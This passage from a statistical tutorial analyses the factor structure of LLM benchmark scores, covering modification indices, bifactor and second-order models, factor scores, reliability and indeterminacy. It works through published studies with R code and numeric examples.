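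If U is 40 and I is 400, the expected change is 0.1 and the index is 4. With ten times as many language models, U and I are both ten times as large, so the expected change is still 0.1 but the index is 40. Even a trivial residual correlation can have a large index in a large sample, so the index is best read together with the expected change. An index above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, provided the analyst chose the pair of benchmarks in advance.

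In lavaan, one line lists the pairs from the largest index to the smallest:

```r
modindices(fit, op = "~~", sort. = TRUE)
```

The column `mi` holds the index, `epc` the expected change, and `sepc.all` the same change expressed as a residual correlation. The change is positive when two benchmarks correlate more strongly than the factor implies and negative when they correlate less strongly.

Neither number identifies the cause. One possible cause, which Hardy and colleagues give as an example, is a trait that the factor model leaves out, such as how well a language model keeps to the required answer format. If a one-unit increase in the trait changes the scores on two benchmarks by b₁ and b₂ points, the trait adds b₁b₂ times its variance to their covariance. A single omitted trait can therefore create residual correlations between many pairs of benchmarks, including negative correlations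 where it raises one score and lowers the other.

### Federiakin's stepwise additions

Federiakin used modification indices to improve the fit of his one-factor models. He freed the residual correlation expected to improve fit the most, refitted the model, checked the new indices and repeated the process. He calls this a greedy algorithm because it makes the best single change at each step without checking whether another combination of changes would be better overall.

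The revised model for version 1 of the leaderboard includes two residual correlations, −0.564 between HellaSwag and TruthfulQA and 0.400 between MMLU and GSM8K. A third addition was dropped because it made a residual variance negative. With the two correlations, RMSEA fell from 0.304 to 0.209 and CFI rose from 0.901 to 0.964, but the fit was still poor by RMSEA.

Federiakin attributes the residual correlation between MMLU and GSM8K to the many science and mathematics questions in MMLU. This explanation is convincing, and an analyst could have predicted the correlation before seeing any scores. He attributes the negative residual correlation between HellaSwag and TruthfulQA (−0.564) to a conflict between vague common sense and factual accuracy. This conflict can't be very strong, because given the two benchmarks' residual variances, it lowers their implied correlation only from 0.61 to 0.46.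 Language models that do better on one still tend to do better on the other.

Federiakin added four residual correlations to the model for the chance-corrected scores from version 2. He reports the AIC after each step. Because the AIC is −2 times the log-likelihood plus 2 for every free parameter, we can work out the ordinary chi-square at each stage.

| Added pair, in order | Residual correlation | Change in implied correlation | Chi-square afterwards |
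|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 118.2 |
| BBH and MuSR | 0.225 | +0.05 | 78.4 |
| GPQA and MMLU-Pro | 0.181 | +0.04 | 57.0 |
| IFEval and MuSR | −0.107 | −0.07 | 39.3 |
| GPQA and MuSR | 0.097 | +0.06 | 25.3 |

The changes in the third column are small. The value of 0.225 for BBH and MuSR looks large only because the factor leaves little of BBH's variance unexplained. Together, the four additions lowered RMSEA from 0.092 to 0.052 and SRMR from 0.028 to 0.016, and raised CFI from 0.979 to 0.996. They hardly affected the loadings. MuSR's changed the most, falling from 0.547 to 0.521.

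Federiakin chose AIC over the stricter BIC, which he considers too prone to oversimplify. The choice made no difference here because every addition lowered chi-square by at least 14, while BIC adds a penalty of ln(1,543), or 7.3, per parameter, compared with 2 for AIC.

For the raw scores of the same language models, the same procedure chose five pairs, and only two of them match:

| Pair | Raw scores | Corrected scores |
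|---|---|---|
| GPQA and MuSR | 0.219 | 0.097 |
| IFEval and MuSR | −0.162 | −0.107 |
| MATH and MMLU-Pro | 0.209 | not added |
| IFEval and GPQA | −0.207 | not added |
| IFEval and MATH | 0.123 | not added |
| BBH and MuSR | not added | 0.225 |
| GPQA and MMLU-Pro | not added | 0.181 |

The raw model also ended with a good fit (RMSEA 0.057, CFI 0.997). But two lists of five and four pairs drawn at random from the 15 would share at least two pairs about 40% of the time. The overlap is therefore weak evidence that the procedure found stable features of the benchmarks, although both shared pairs have the same sign in each analysis.

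Federiakin explains the residual correlation between GPQA and MuSR differently for the raw and corrected scores. For the raw scores, he finds the correlation puzzling and suggests that expert knowledge requires holding a lot of context. For the corrected scores, he suggests that both benchmarks require several steps of reasoning. Either could be right, but it is easy to think of something that any two benchmarks have in common. The correlation might also arise because scores don't rise linearly with general ability. Many language models do little better than guess on GPQA and MuSR, so scores on both may rise only among the stronger models. A linear factor model would then mispredict both scores in the same way, which would leave a positive residual correlation.

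The negative link between IFEval and MuSR has the best support. Federiakin suggests that developers tune some language models for strict compliance and others for open-ended reasoning. Hardy and colleagues analyzed individual questions and found that their factor models overestimated the relation between these two benchmarks more than between any other pair. They also found that one kind of training is associated with higher scores on the IFEval factor and lower scores on the MuSR factor. But both studies used the same leaderboard, so nobody has yet confirmed the link in a separate set of language models.

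### Searching and testing on the same data

The limit of 3.84 for a modification index applies only when the analyst chose the pair in advance. An analyst who picks the largest of 15 indices needs a higher limit, because even if a single factor were exactly right, at least one of the 15 would exceed 3.84 in up to 54% of samples. Dividing the 5% error rate by 15 raises the limit to about 8.6. Federiakin's four additions to the corrected model all exceed this limit, lowering chi-square by 39.7, 21.4, 17.7 and 14.1.

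The four pairs might not pass if the analysis allowed for related language models. In the earlier invented example of 200 families, dependence multiplied the sampling variance of the covariances by 5.75. Dividing the four reductions by 5.75 gives 6.9, 3.7, 3.1 and 2.4, all below the limit. We don't know the real multiplier for this leaderboard, so we can't tell how many of the four pairs reflect more than a few large families.

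The search for residual correlations also makes the final fit indices weaker evidence for the model. The one-factor model starts with nine degrees of freedom, and each added residual correlation uses one. Nine suitable additions would normally reproduce every observed correlation exactly, so an analyst who keeps adding them until the indices are acceptable will almost always succeed. Four additions can be chosen from the 15 pairs of benchmarks in 1,365 ways. An RMSEA of 0.052 after such a search measures how well the chosen model fits this sample, but it is no longer a fair test of the hypothesis that one factor is enough.

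A held-out sample provides a fair test. The analyst divides the language models into two parts, searches for residual correlations in one part, and then fits the chosen structure to the other without further changes. Whole families have to stay together, because otherwise the second part would contain near-copies of language models from the first:

```r
families <- unique(scores$family)
chosen <- sample(families, floor(length(families) / 2))
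search_set <- subset(scores, family %in% chosen)
test_set <- subset(scores, !(family %in% chosen))
```

A residual correlation passes if, in the test set, it has the same sign and roughly the same size, and its confidence interval excludes zero. If it shrinks towards zero, the analyst should remove it. Version 2 of the leaderboard has enough data for this test, because its final table has about three times as many rows as Federiakin used. An analyst could test his four pairs on the later entries, leaving out every model family in his sample.

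### Three ways to add abilities

A residual correlation links only two benchmarks. If three or more share something, adding a factor makes more sense. Three structures are common, and they reflect different assumptions about ability.

In a correlated-factors model, each benchmark depends on one of several abilities:

y = μ + λf + ε.

Here f is the ability behind one group of benchmarks, such as mathematics, and the abilities behind different groups may correlate. For standardized scores, the implied correlation between two benchmarks is λ₁λ₂ if they are in the same group and λ₁λ₂φ₁₂ if they are in different groups, where φ₁₂ is the correlation between the two groups' abilities. This structure includes several distinct abilities but doesn't explain why they correlate.

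A second-order model adds an explanation, which is that each narrower ability depends on general ability θ:

f = γθ + δ.

The remainder δ belongs to the narrower ability alone. The implied correlation between benchmarks in different groups is now λ₁γ₁λ₂γ₂. In this model, general ability affects benchmark scores only through the narrower abilities. Testing the model's account of how those abilities correlate requires at least four of them, because with only three, their three correlations determine the three values of γ exactly, just as the correlations among three benchmarks determine their loadings.

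In a bifactor model, general ability affects every benchmark directly, and each group has an additional factor s:

y = μ + λθ + κs + ε.

The factors are uncorrelated, so two benchmarks with general-factor loadings λ₁ and λ₂ and group-factor loadings κ₁ and κ₂ have an implied correlation of λ₁λ₂ + κ₁κ₂ if they are in the same group and λ₁λ₂ if they are in different groups. Each group factor represents only the part of an ability that the general factor doesn't explain. A language model with a high score on the mathematics factor is therefore better at mathematics than its general ability predicts, but it may still be bad at it.

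The second-order model is a restricted version of the bifactor model. Suppose two tests have loadings of 0.9 and 0.6 on mathematical ability, which has a loading of 0.8 on general ability. Their loadings on general ability are then 0.72 and 0.48. The part of mathematical ability that general ability doesn't explain has a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.8²), or 0.6, so the tests' loadings on that part are 0.54 and 0.36. The ratio of the general loading to the specific loading is therefore 4 to 3 for both tests. A bifactor model lets this ratio differ from test to test, so it always fits at least as well, and a better fit alone is not enough reason to prefer it.

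Six benchmark averages leave little room for any of these structures. A group factor for two benchmarks adds nothing beyond a residual correlation between them, because that one correlation determines only the product κ₁κ₂, not κ₁ and κ₂ separately. A factor for a single benchmark can't be distinguished from that benchmark's residual.

Federiakin argues against additional factors because each one needs a theory and because the factors would correlate so highly that the estimation would fail. But a residual correlation also needs a theory, since it amounts to a small factor behind two benchmarks, and he added four or five residual correlations on version 2. As for the correlation between factors, Ilić and Gignac found two exploratory factors that correlated at 0.78, which is high but well short of 1.

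### Twelve tests, nine of them from MMLU

Ilić and Gignac planned to fit a second-order factor model to the scores of 591 language models, with four abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of human intelligence. Three of their 12 tests were HellaSwag, GSM8K and WinoGrande. They assembled the other nine from MMLU subjects, for example by combining international law, business ethics and philosophy. For some tests, they left out questions that did not correlate positively with the total score, which helps make a test consistent but also removes some evidence against a common ability.

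The planned structure failed because it gave negative residual variances, so the researchers turned to exploratory analysis. Parallel analysis suggested one factor, but a one-factor model had a TLI of only 0.814. Two factors raised it to 0.870, below their minimum of 0.95. They then specified a bifactor model, with a general factor underlying all 12 tests and one nested factor for knowledge and reading. They also let the residuals of HellaSwag and WinoGrande correlate, as well as those of the European and US history tests, because the tests in each pair were highly correlated. They added a third residual correlation, between two tests of school mathematics, based on a modification index.

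| Result of the final bifactor model | Value |
|---|---|
| Chi-square (44 degrees of freedom) | 250.42 |
| CFI | 0.984 |
| TLI | 0.977 |
| RMSEA | 0.089 |
| SRMR | 0.025 |
| Average loading on the general factor | 0.81 |
| Range of these loadings | 0.64 to 0.96 |
| Average loading on the nested factor | 0.50 |
| Variance explained by the general factor | 65.6% |

RMSEA exceeds the researchers' own limit of 0.08. They accepted the factor model anyway because SRMR was low, and cited simulations in which RMSEA was overly sensitive to residual correlations that the model left out. This is a reason to accept the model as an approximation, but if such correlations did raise RMSEA here, some of the tests still share variance that neither factor explains.

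The choice of which tests load on the nested factor also affects what the general factor means. The 44 degrees of freedom imply that there are seven, the six knowledge and reading tests and one more. The seventh must be HellaSwag, because general ability alone would give it a correlation of about 0.56 with the ethics and law test, and the observed correlation is 0.85. The five remaining tests are all mathematical and have no group factor of their own, so whatever they share goes into the general factor, apart from the one residual correlation. As one would expect, a mathematics test has the highest general loading, 0.96. If Ilić and Gignac had used the nested factor for the mathematics tests instead, the three knowledge tests, which are almost perfectly correlated, would probably have had the highest general loadings.

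The study's reliance on MMLU is another weakness, because MMLU questions share a four-option format and three of the mathematics tests draw on the same subject, elementary mathematics. The published correlations don't suggest that this common source produced the strong general factor. The 36 pairs of tests within MMLU correlate at 0.74 on average, only slightly higher than the 0.71 average for the 30 pairs that involve HellaSwag, GSM8K or WinoGrande. But the study covers only four sources of questions, so it provides less evidence of how general the factor is than the number of tests suggests.

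### Six structures and 400 sets of questions

Hardy and colleagues could compare more structures because they had 4,287 language models' answers to individual questions. They drew 400 random sets of questions from the six benchmarks of version 2 and fitted the same six structures to each set. Repeating the analysis this way shows whether a conclusion depends on particular questions.

They also ran two checks that the other studies lack. The first was the test on held-out answers described in the previous section, where an AUC of 0.5 is chance level. For the second, they shuffled the benchmark labels, so that a factor meant for MATH might receive questions from GPQA and BBH. If a structure still fits well after shuffling, its good fit comes from its flexibility rather than from the benchmarks.

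| Structure | AUC (median) | CFI | CFI with shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, uncorrelated benchmark factors | 0.90 | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| One general factor | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Second-order | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Correlated benchmark factors | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Bifactor | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Bifactor with correlated benchmark factors | 0.58 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

The CFI values are averages across the sets, so they differ somewhat from the medians in the previous section. Shuffling the labels cannot affect a single general factor, which does not use them.

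The model with uncorrelated benchmark factors fitted very badly, which is strong evidence that performance on different benchmarks is related. Hardy and colleagues preferred the ordinary bifactor model because it fitted relatively well, gave the best predictions, and was simpler and easier to interpret than the version with correlated benchmark factors. It also fitted significantly better than every simpler structure in all 400 sets, but the more complicated bifactor model fitted significantly better still in all 400. Significance tests were therefore not enough to choose between the models, because almost any extra parameter is significant with data from thousands of language models.

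The preference over the more complicated model therefore depends largely on the AUC. Hardy and colleagues attribute the low medians of 0.55 and 0.58 to overfitting, but that probably isn't the whole explanation. Letting six benchmark factors correlate adds only 15 parameters, and each set had about 3,000 language models. The mean AUCs, 0.73 and 0.77, are also much higher than the medians. Perhaps the estimation or scoring failed in some sets, in which case the low values would be weak evidence about the structures themselves. The comparison with the second-order model doesn't have this problem, but the advantage there is small (0.91 against 0.89).

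Shuffling the benchmark labels showed that they carry real information, though less than the fit suggests. The bifactor model's CFI is 0.083 higher than the single-factor model's with the true labels and 0.037 higher with random labels, so a little under half of the advantage comes from flexibility. For the bifactor model with correlated benchmark factors, flexibility accounts for 87% of the advantage. RMSEA, which penalizes extra parameters more, gives clearer evidence that the labels matter in the ordinary bifactor model. Shuffling raises that model's RMSEA from 0.049 to 0.058, almost the same as the single-factor model's 0.059.

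Even Hardy and colleagues' best structures underestimated the relations between questions from different benchmarks. They conclude that these questions share something beyond general ability. Possible causes include overlapping skills and features of the evaluation itself, such as the answer format.

They also warn that bifactor models tend to overestimate the general factor in human data, and that nobody has studied whether they do so for language models. This could happen if, for example, mathematics and knowledge are separate abilities that correlate at 0.5 because developers usually improve both at once. Suppose there are three tests of each, all with loadings of 0.8. The correlations are then 0.64 within each group and 0.32 between groups. A bifactor model reproduces these perfectly by giving each test a loading of 0.57 on a general factor and 0.57 on its group factor. Half of what the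 tests in each group share then appears to come from general ability, although no such ability was involved. Similarly, if a habit such as formatting answers correctly helps on every benchmark, the general factor will include its effect.

### One factor, three factors or eight

Other studies have found different numbers of abilities, partly because they used different tasks and methods. Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 language models on 27 tasks from HELM, a 2022 collection of benchmarks. Using a rule that balances fit against simplicity, they chose three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next piece of text) and reasoning. Together, these accounted for 82% of the variance. Reasoning correlated at 0.51 with comprehension and at 0.22 with language modelling, though with only 29 models the true value of the second correlation could easily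 be zero.

The fit was poor, with a CFI of 0.70 and an RMSEA of 0.26. Burnell and colleagues attribute this to the small sample. They also ran a Bayesian analysis, which they expected to work better with few cases, and found nearly the same factors. But the Bayesian analysis used the same 29 language models, and the reasoning factor depends heavily on two of them. The InstructGPT versions text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 have reasoning scores of 3.11 and 3.58, while the next highest score is 1.04. These two closely related models account for 78% of the variance in reasoning scores, so the factor mostly separates them from the other 27. The study was an important start, but its three factors are weak evidence about the structure of abilities in later language models.

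*From Benchmarks to Skills* found eight factors in the scores of 60 language models on 44 tasks. It kept factors that explained more variance than a single average task, and also aimed to explain 85% of the total variance. With such rules, a larger and more varied set of tasks will usually produce more factors. The method also requires the factors to be uncorrelated, so correlations between them can't reveal a general ability. The result does not contradict a strong general factor, and the paper does not claim that eight is the one correct number.

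Han, 九門 and 谷中 (2026) ran the broadest test of structures from human psychology, asking in *LLMの知能は人間と同様の構造を持つか？* whether the intelligence of language models has the same structure as that of humans. They tested 88 language models on 54 tasks, mostly from BIG-Bench Hard and from AGIEval, a collection of university entrance and professional exams. One structure used the same four CHC abilities as Ilić and Gignac. Another used four levels (remembering, understanding, applying and analysing) from Bloom's taxonomy, which classifies stages of learning. They derived a third from the scores with a clustering algorithm.

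| Structure | All tasks: CFI | All tasks: RMSEA | AGIEval only: CFI | AGIEval only: RMSEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom | 0.459 | 0.236 | 0.983 | 0.138 |
| CHC | 0.462 | 0.219 | 0.744 | 0.264 |
| Derived from the scores | 0.757 | 0.150 | 0.859 | 0.199 |

When all 54 tasks were included, both human theories fit very badly. This is partly because 88 language models are too few to estimate 1,431 correlations between tasks, and chi-square tends to be too high when the sample is that small. But the structure derived from the scores fit much better with equally few language models, so sample size can't explain everything. Some assignments of tasks to factors were also doubtful. For example, the only task assigned to Bloom's level of remembering was counting objects.

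Han and colleagues then tried smaller sets of tasks. They provisionally accepted the Bloom structure for AGIEval alone, arguing that RMSEA is unreliable with fewer than 200 cases. The Bloom structure's CFI of 0.983 is far higher than the 0.744 for CHC, but it includes only nine of the 21 AGIEval tasks, while the CHC structure includes all of them. With nine tasks, there are far fewer chances for misfit.

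Han and colleagues also accepted a three-factor structure derived from the data, after replacing the AGIEval and BIG-Bench Hard tasks with one average for each collection. Its CFI was 0.984 and its RMSEA 0.112. They note that many of the individual tasks were too hard for any language model, and that averaging reduces the influence of those tasks. Since they made these changes after seeing the poor fit, both accepted structures need to be tested on new language models. They did not fit a single general factor, so the study doesn't show whether one would have fit better or worse than the structures based on human theories.

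### Choosing between structures

These results suggest some rules for an analyst whose one-factor model fits badly:

- Check the scores before changing the structure. Near-duplicate benchmarks, floors and a few extreme language models can all produce misfit that looks like an additional ability.
- Write down the rival structures in advance, with a reason for each based on the content of the benchmarks. A link between MMLU and GSM8K belongs on such a list because both contain mathematics. If the reason comes to mind only after the result, treat the link as a hypothesis for the next data set.
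- Use a residual correlation when two benchmarks share something, and a factor when at least three do. If six averages leave too few degrees of freedom, obtain scores for the separate tasks or questions.
- Test every change on families of language models that played no part in the search, and report how many changes were tried.
- When there are several tasks or questions per benchmark, fit the same structure with shuffled labels. Count only the part of its advantage that disappears.
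- Choose between a second-order and a bifactor model mainly by the purpose of the analysis. A developer who wants to know what a language model can do in mathematics needs the whole mathematical ability, which the second-order model provides. To find out whether a training method improved mathematics beyond its effect on general ability, the developer needs the bifactor model's group factor.
- Compare the general loadings under all the structures that remain plausible. If they barely differ, as in Federiakin's corrected analysis, the simplest structure is usually good enough for estimating general ability. If they differ a lot, the general factor depends on the analyst's choice of structure, and a report should give the results for each one.

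## Computing ability scores and their uncertainty

After choosing a factor model, the analyst can use its loadings and residual variances to compute each language model's factor score, a weighted combination of benchmark scores that estimates general ability. The loadings and residual variances also determine the score's standard error. With Federiakin's estimates, the score depends almost entirely on two of the six benchmarks.

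### Deriving the weights

Suppose we know the loadings and residual variances, and a language model has standardized scores z₁ to z₆, meaning standard deviations above or below the sample average. The factor model assumes that abilities follow a standard normal distribution, so an ability θ far from 0 is unlikely before we see any scores. It also implies that the score on benchmark j should be close to λⱼθ, with variance ψⱼ. Multiplying these probabilities together and taking the logarithm gives, apart from a constant,

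−½ [θ² + Σ (zⱼ − λⱼθ)² / ψⱼ].

The most probable ability makes the bracket as small as possible. Setting the derivative to zero gives θ = Σ λⱼ(zⱼ − λⱼθ) / ψⱼ, and solving for θ gives

θ̂ = Σ (λⱼ/ψⱼ) zⱼ / (1 + Σ λⱼ²/ψⱼ).

This is the regression factor score, which Federiakin uses. It is also known as the Thomson score (Peeters, 2026, *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation*). The denominator is the same for every language model, so the ranking depends only on the weights λⱼ/ψⱼ. The 1 in the denominator pulls all scores slightly towards the average. Bartlett's score, another common method, omits the 1, which changes the scale but not the order when there is only one factor.

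For the chance-corrected scores on version 2 of the leaderboard, Federiakin's initial estimates give these weights:

| Benchmark | Loading λ | Residual variance ψ | λ/ψ | Share of weight | λ²/ψ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | 0.970 | 0.060 | 16.17 | 53% | 15.68 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.955 | 0.088 | 10.85 | 35% | 10.36 |
| GPQA | 0.652 | 0.575 | 1.13 | 4% | 0.74 |
| IFEval | 0.591 | 0.651 | 0.91 | 3% | 0.54 |
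| MATH level 5 | 0.567 | 0.678 | 0.84 | 3% | 0.47 |
| MuSR | 0.547 | 0.700 | 0.78 | 3% | 0.43 |
| Total | | | 30.68 | | 28.22 |

BBH's loading is less than twice MuSR's, but its weight is about 21 times as large because its residual variance is much smaller. Small residual variances are hard to estimate precisely. Moving BBH's residual variance from the upper to the lower end of its 95% confidence interval, with everything else fixed, raises BBH's share of the total weight from 43% to 68%.

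Residual correlations also change the weights, because the software replaces λⱼ/ψⱼ with the corresponding entry of Ψ⁻¹λ, where Ψ includes the residual covariances. With the four residual correlations that Federiakin added, MuSR's weight becomes slightly negative, at about −1% of the total. An unexpectedly good MuSR result suggests that some of the BBH score comes from what the two benchmarks share beyond general ability, so the formula discounts that part of the BBH score. The effect is tiny, but a developer could in principle raise a model's score by doing worse on MuSR, which would be awkward on a public leaderboard.

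### Two language models with the same average

Two invented language models, P and Q, both average 24% on the six benchmarks. The table gives their chance-corrected percentages and their standardized scores after the logit transformation.

| Benchmark | P, percent | P, standardized | Q, percent | Q, standardized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | 45 | 1.11 | 25 | 0.22 |
| MMLU-Pro | 41 | 0.97 | 20 | 0.12 |
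| GPQA | 8 | 0.52 | 4 | 0.23 |
| IFEval | 35 | −0.19 | 75 | 1.33 |
| MATH level 5 | 5 | 0.36 | 12 | 0.68 |
| MuSR | 10 | 0.36 | 8 | 0.07 |
| Factor score | | 1.01 | | 0.24 |

P's factor score is 0.77 standard deviations higher than Q's. BBH and MMLU-Pro contribute 0.97 of P's 1.01. Q follows instructions far better, but IFEval has so little weight that this hardly helps. Raising Q's IFEval score from 75% to 90% would increase its factor score by only 0.03, while raising its BBH score from 25% to 30% would increase it by 0.14.

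Whether P should rank above Q depends on what the ranking is for. Someone choosing a language model to fill in forms in a strict format should probably prefer Q. The factor score is also easier to manipulate than the average, because BBH has more than half the weight and a developer whose training data contain its questions will score higher on it.

### The standard error and what it leaves out

As a function of θ, the bracket in the derivation is a parabola, and the more sharply it curves, the more precisely the scores determine ability. The variance of the remaining uncertainty, called the posterior variance, is

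1 / (1 + Σ λⱼ²/ψⱼ) = 1 / (1 + 28.22) = 0.034.

Statisticians call the sum in the denominator the information. The standard error is the square root of the posterior variance, or 0.18. A 95% interval extends 0.36 on either side of the factor score, so the interval for P runs from 0.64 to 1.37. For a language model of average ability, an interval this wide covers 28% of a normal distribution, or more than 400 places in a ranking of 1,543. The standard error of a difference between two language models is √2 times as large, or 0.26, so the gap between P and Q is larger than we would expect from chance.

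Federiakin gives two versions of the variance formula, and the first has a minus sign where there should be a plus. With these loadings it would give 1 / (1 − 28.22), a negative variance. The second version is correct, so the minus sign is probably a misprint.

In lavaan, two lines return the scores and their standard error:

```r
ability <- lavPredict(fit, method = "regression", se = "standard")
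attr(ability, "se")
```

This calculation treats the loadings and residual variances as known, although the analyst estimated them from a sample. To include the uncertainty in those estimates, the analyst can resample whole families of language models with replacement, refit the factor model, rescore every language model, and repeat the process a few hundred times. The variation in a language model's score across repetitions is in addition to the 0.034.

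The standard error also assumes that the one-factor structure is right, so it can be badly misleading when that structure is wrong. On version 1, where one factor fits much worse, the same formula gives a standard error of only 0.07. The value is this small because ARC, a set of school science questions, has almost no residual variance in that analysis. The formula therefore treats ARC as a nearly perfect measure of ability and gives it about 88% of the weight.

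Another limitation is that the linear factor model gives every language model the same standard error, even though ability is harder to estimate for a language model that guesses on half the benchmarks than for one in the middle of the range. Federiakin points out that models of individual questions usually give larger standard errors at very high and very low abilities, because few questions are informative there.

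### Two kinds of reliability

Federiakin describes his reliabilities of 0.789 for the corrected data and 0.579 for the raw data as those of the factor scores, but his formula is for the plain sum of the six logits:

reliability of the sum = (Σ λⱼ)² / variance of the sum.

He calculated it after adding residual correlations, so the table uses his revised estimates, in logits.

| | Corrected | Raw |
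|---|---|---|
| Sum of the loadings | 6.50 | 3.43 |
| Its square, the variance from the factor | 42.3 | 11.8 |
| Sum of the residual variances | 11.3 | 7.7 |
| Twice the sum of the residual covariances | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Variance of the sum | 54.0 | 20.2 |
| Reliability of the sum | 0.78 | 0.58 |

The results are within 0.01 of the reported figures. The differences probably arise because Federiakin divides by the observed variance of the sum instead of the variance implied by the factor model.

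In the corrected data, MATH and GPQA account for 9.8 of the 11.3 units of residual variance. The factor score gives these two benchmarks less than 7% of the weight, so the reliability of the sum is a poor guide to the reliability of the factor score.

For the factor score, the relevant number is its squared correlation with the factor. *Reliability estimates for three factor score predictors* shows that this equals the score's reliability when each test depends on a single factor and the factors are uncorrelated, as in the *Reliability estimates for three factor score predictors* (2016) analysis of the regression score. The formula is

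squared correlation = information / (1 + information) = 28.22 / 29.22 = 0.97.

The same calculation for the raw scores gives 0.98. Federiakin considers 0.789 too low for high-stakes decisions, but if the factor model is right, the factor scores are much more reliable than that. *How does the elimination of group mean-differences affect factor score determinacy?* (2023) recommends that a factor score share at least 80% or 90% of its variance with the factor, and the factor scores also meet this standard.

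Most of this reliability comes from two benchmarks. BBH alone has a squared correlation of 0.94 with the factor. Adding MMLU-Pro raises it to 0.963, and adding the other four raises it only to 0.966. A reliability of 0.97 is therefore no evidence that the score covers a wide range of skills.

### Factor indeterminacy

Even if we knew every loading exactly, the benchmark scores would not determine the abilities. For each language model, we have six observed scores but seven unknowns, one ability and six residuals. Peeters traces the discovery of this problem, called factor indeterminacy, to Edwin Wilson's review of a 1927 book by Spearman. Wilson noticed that several sets of scores could serve equally well as Spearman's *g*.

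We can construct such sets ourselves. Give each language model a random number s, with mean 0 and variance 1, that has nothing to do with its benchmark scores. Then define two versions of its ability:

θ′ = θ̂ + 0.185s and θ″ = θ̂ − 0.185s.

The factor scores θ̂ have a variance of 0.966 and the random part adds 0.034, so θ′ and θ″ both have a variance of 1, as the factor model requires. If we subtract λⱼθ′ from each benchmark score, the remainders have the right variances and are uncorrelated with θ′ and with each other. The same is true for θ″. Both therefore satisfy every assumption of the factor model and reproduce the same covariances, although they assign different abilities to the same language models.

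The correlation between the two sets is 0.966 − 0.034, or 0.93, which is the lowest any two admissible sets can have. In general, this minimum is 2ρ² − 1, where ρ² is the squared correlation between the factor score and the factor. At a ρ² of 0.5, two admissible sets can be uncorrelated. If we dropped BBH and MMLU-Pro and kept the loadings of the other four benchmarks, ρ² would be 0.69 and the minimum correlation would be 0.37.

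The indeterminacy remains even when the loadings are known exactly, so adding language models does not reduce it. Adding benchmarks that reflect the same factor does, as the mathematician H. T. H. Piaggio showed in the 1930s. Statisticians disagree about how serious the problem is. David Bartholomew argued in the 1980s that it is ordinary uncertainty about an unknown quantity, which a standard error describes well enough. Michael Maraun argued in 1996 that the factor model does not single out one variable as the factor, and Peeters also thinks that Bartholomew's answer leaves the problem unsolved. The disagreement matters little for ranking language models, since both views lead to the same value of 0.034, but it matters more for saying what the factor is.

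### How much the rankings change

Federiakin plotted factor scores against leaderboard averages but did not report rank correlations. On version 1, the best language models were the same by both measures, but those in the middle could change rank considerably. Many models had overlapping error bars, so the leaderboard ranked some above others without good evidence of a difference. On version 2, factor scores from the raw data followed the averages closely. With corrected data, the relation was curved, and the weakest models had much lower factor scores than expected from their averages.

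He compares this with test models that penalize weak respondents for guessing, and suggests that the curve may also reflect slowing gains from scaling. The logit transformation is a simpler explanation for version 2, because it stretches differences near zero, while the leaderboard averages ordinary percentages. If the curve always rises, only the scatter around it changes ranks.

Hardy and colleagues compared how 4,281 language models ranked by general-factor score and on the leaderboard. The rank correlation was 0.86. Kendall's tau was 0.66, which means that about 17% of pairs of language models swapped places. About 90% of the top tenth stayed in the top tenth, but only one of the roughly 43 language models in the top 1% stayed there. In the bottom 1%, 64% remained.

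If both sets of scores were normally distributed, a rank correlation of 0.86 would keep about half of the top 1% and two thirds of the top tenth within those groups. The top tenth was more stable than this, and the top 1% was far less stable. Random noise would not produce this pattern, so some systematic difference probably moved the top 1% down together. Many of them may have been related language models with similar training, which the new scoring affected in similar ways.

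Hardy and colleagues conclude that the top positions are sensitive to noise in the benchmark ecosystem. But their scores differ from leaderboard averages in several ways. They are estimated from answers to individual questions with a bifactor model, and they adjust for the language model's size, type of training and submitter. Each score combines the answers with a prediction from these characteristics, and the predicted ability rises by 1.05 for every tenfold increase in size. If the prediction made up a tenth of the estimate, two language models with identical answers and a tenfold difference in size would get scores about 0.1 apart.

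Such an adjustment can improve estimates when the answers are noisy, but it is hard to justify in a ranking, since a small language model that matches a large one would get a lower score. The study therefore doesn't show how much reweighting the benchmarks alone would change the leaderboard. Federiakin's loadings suggest a smaller effect. If his one-factor model is right, the factor score correlates at 0.95 with a plain average of the standardized logits.

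### Averages and principal components

The same loadings let us compare several ways of summarizing the six benchmarks. The last column assumes that the one-factor model is correct.

| Summary score | Combined weight of BBH and MMLU-Pro | Squared correlation with the factor |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of logits | 23% | 0.79 |
| Average of standardized logits | 33% | 0.87 |
| First principal component | 41% | 0.90 |
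| BBH alone | 100% for BBH | 0.94 |
| Factor score | 88% | 0.97 |

The first principal component is much closer to an equal average than to the factor score. It does not separate shared from residual variance, so it does not concentrate its weight on the two benchmarks with small residuals. It also gives no standard error for a language model's position. Neither drawback matters much for description and prediction.

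BBH alone measures the factor better than an equal average of all six benchmarks does. This is partly because BBH and MMLU-Pro had so much influence on the factor estimate, which weakens the case for running BBH instead of all six. BBH could lose its advantage if another set of benchmarks led to a different factor.

A plain average of standardized scores can replace the factor score only if the loadings are very similar, because the factor score gives a benchmark with a loading of 0.95 more than five times the weight of one with a loading of 0.76. An average is also the better choice when users care about each skill for its own sake. It needs no estimated weights, so adding new language models to the table does not change the old models' scores. Standardizing the scores first prevents the benchmark with the widest spread from dominating the average.

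### Indices for incomplete tables

All these methods work best when every language model has been tested on the same benchmarks, but current models rarely have been. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, built its Epoch Capabilities Index for this situation. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index combines 41 benchmarks and links them through language models that have been tested on more than one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced the approach, which resembles item response theory, a family of statistical models for test questions.

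Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the central equation:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

C is the language model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope, which plays a similar role to a loading. A language model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. As capability rises from 140 to 150, the expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, so ARC-AGI separates language models in this range much better.

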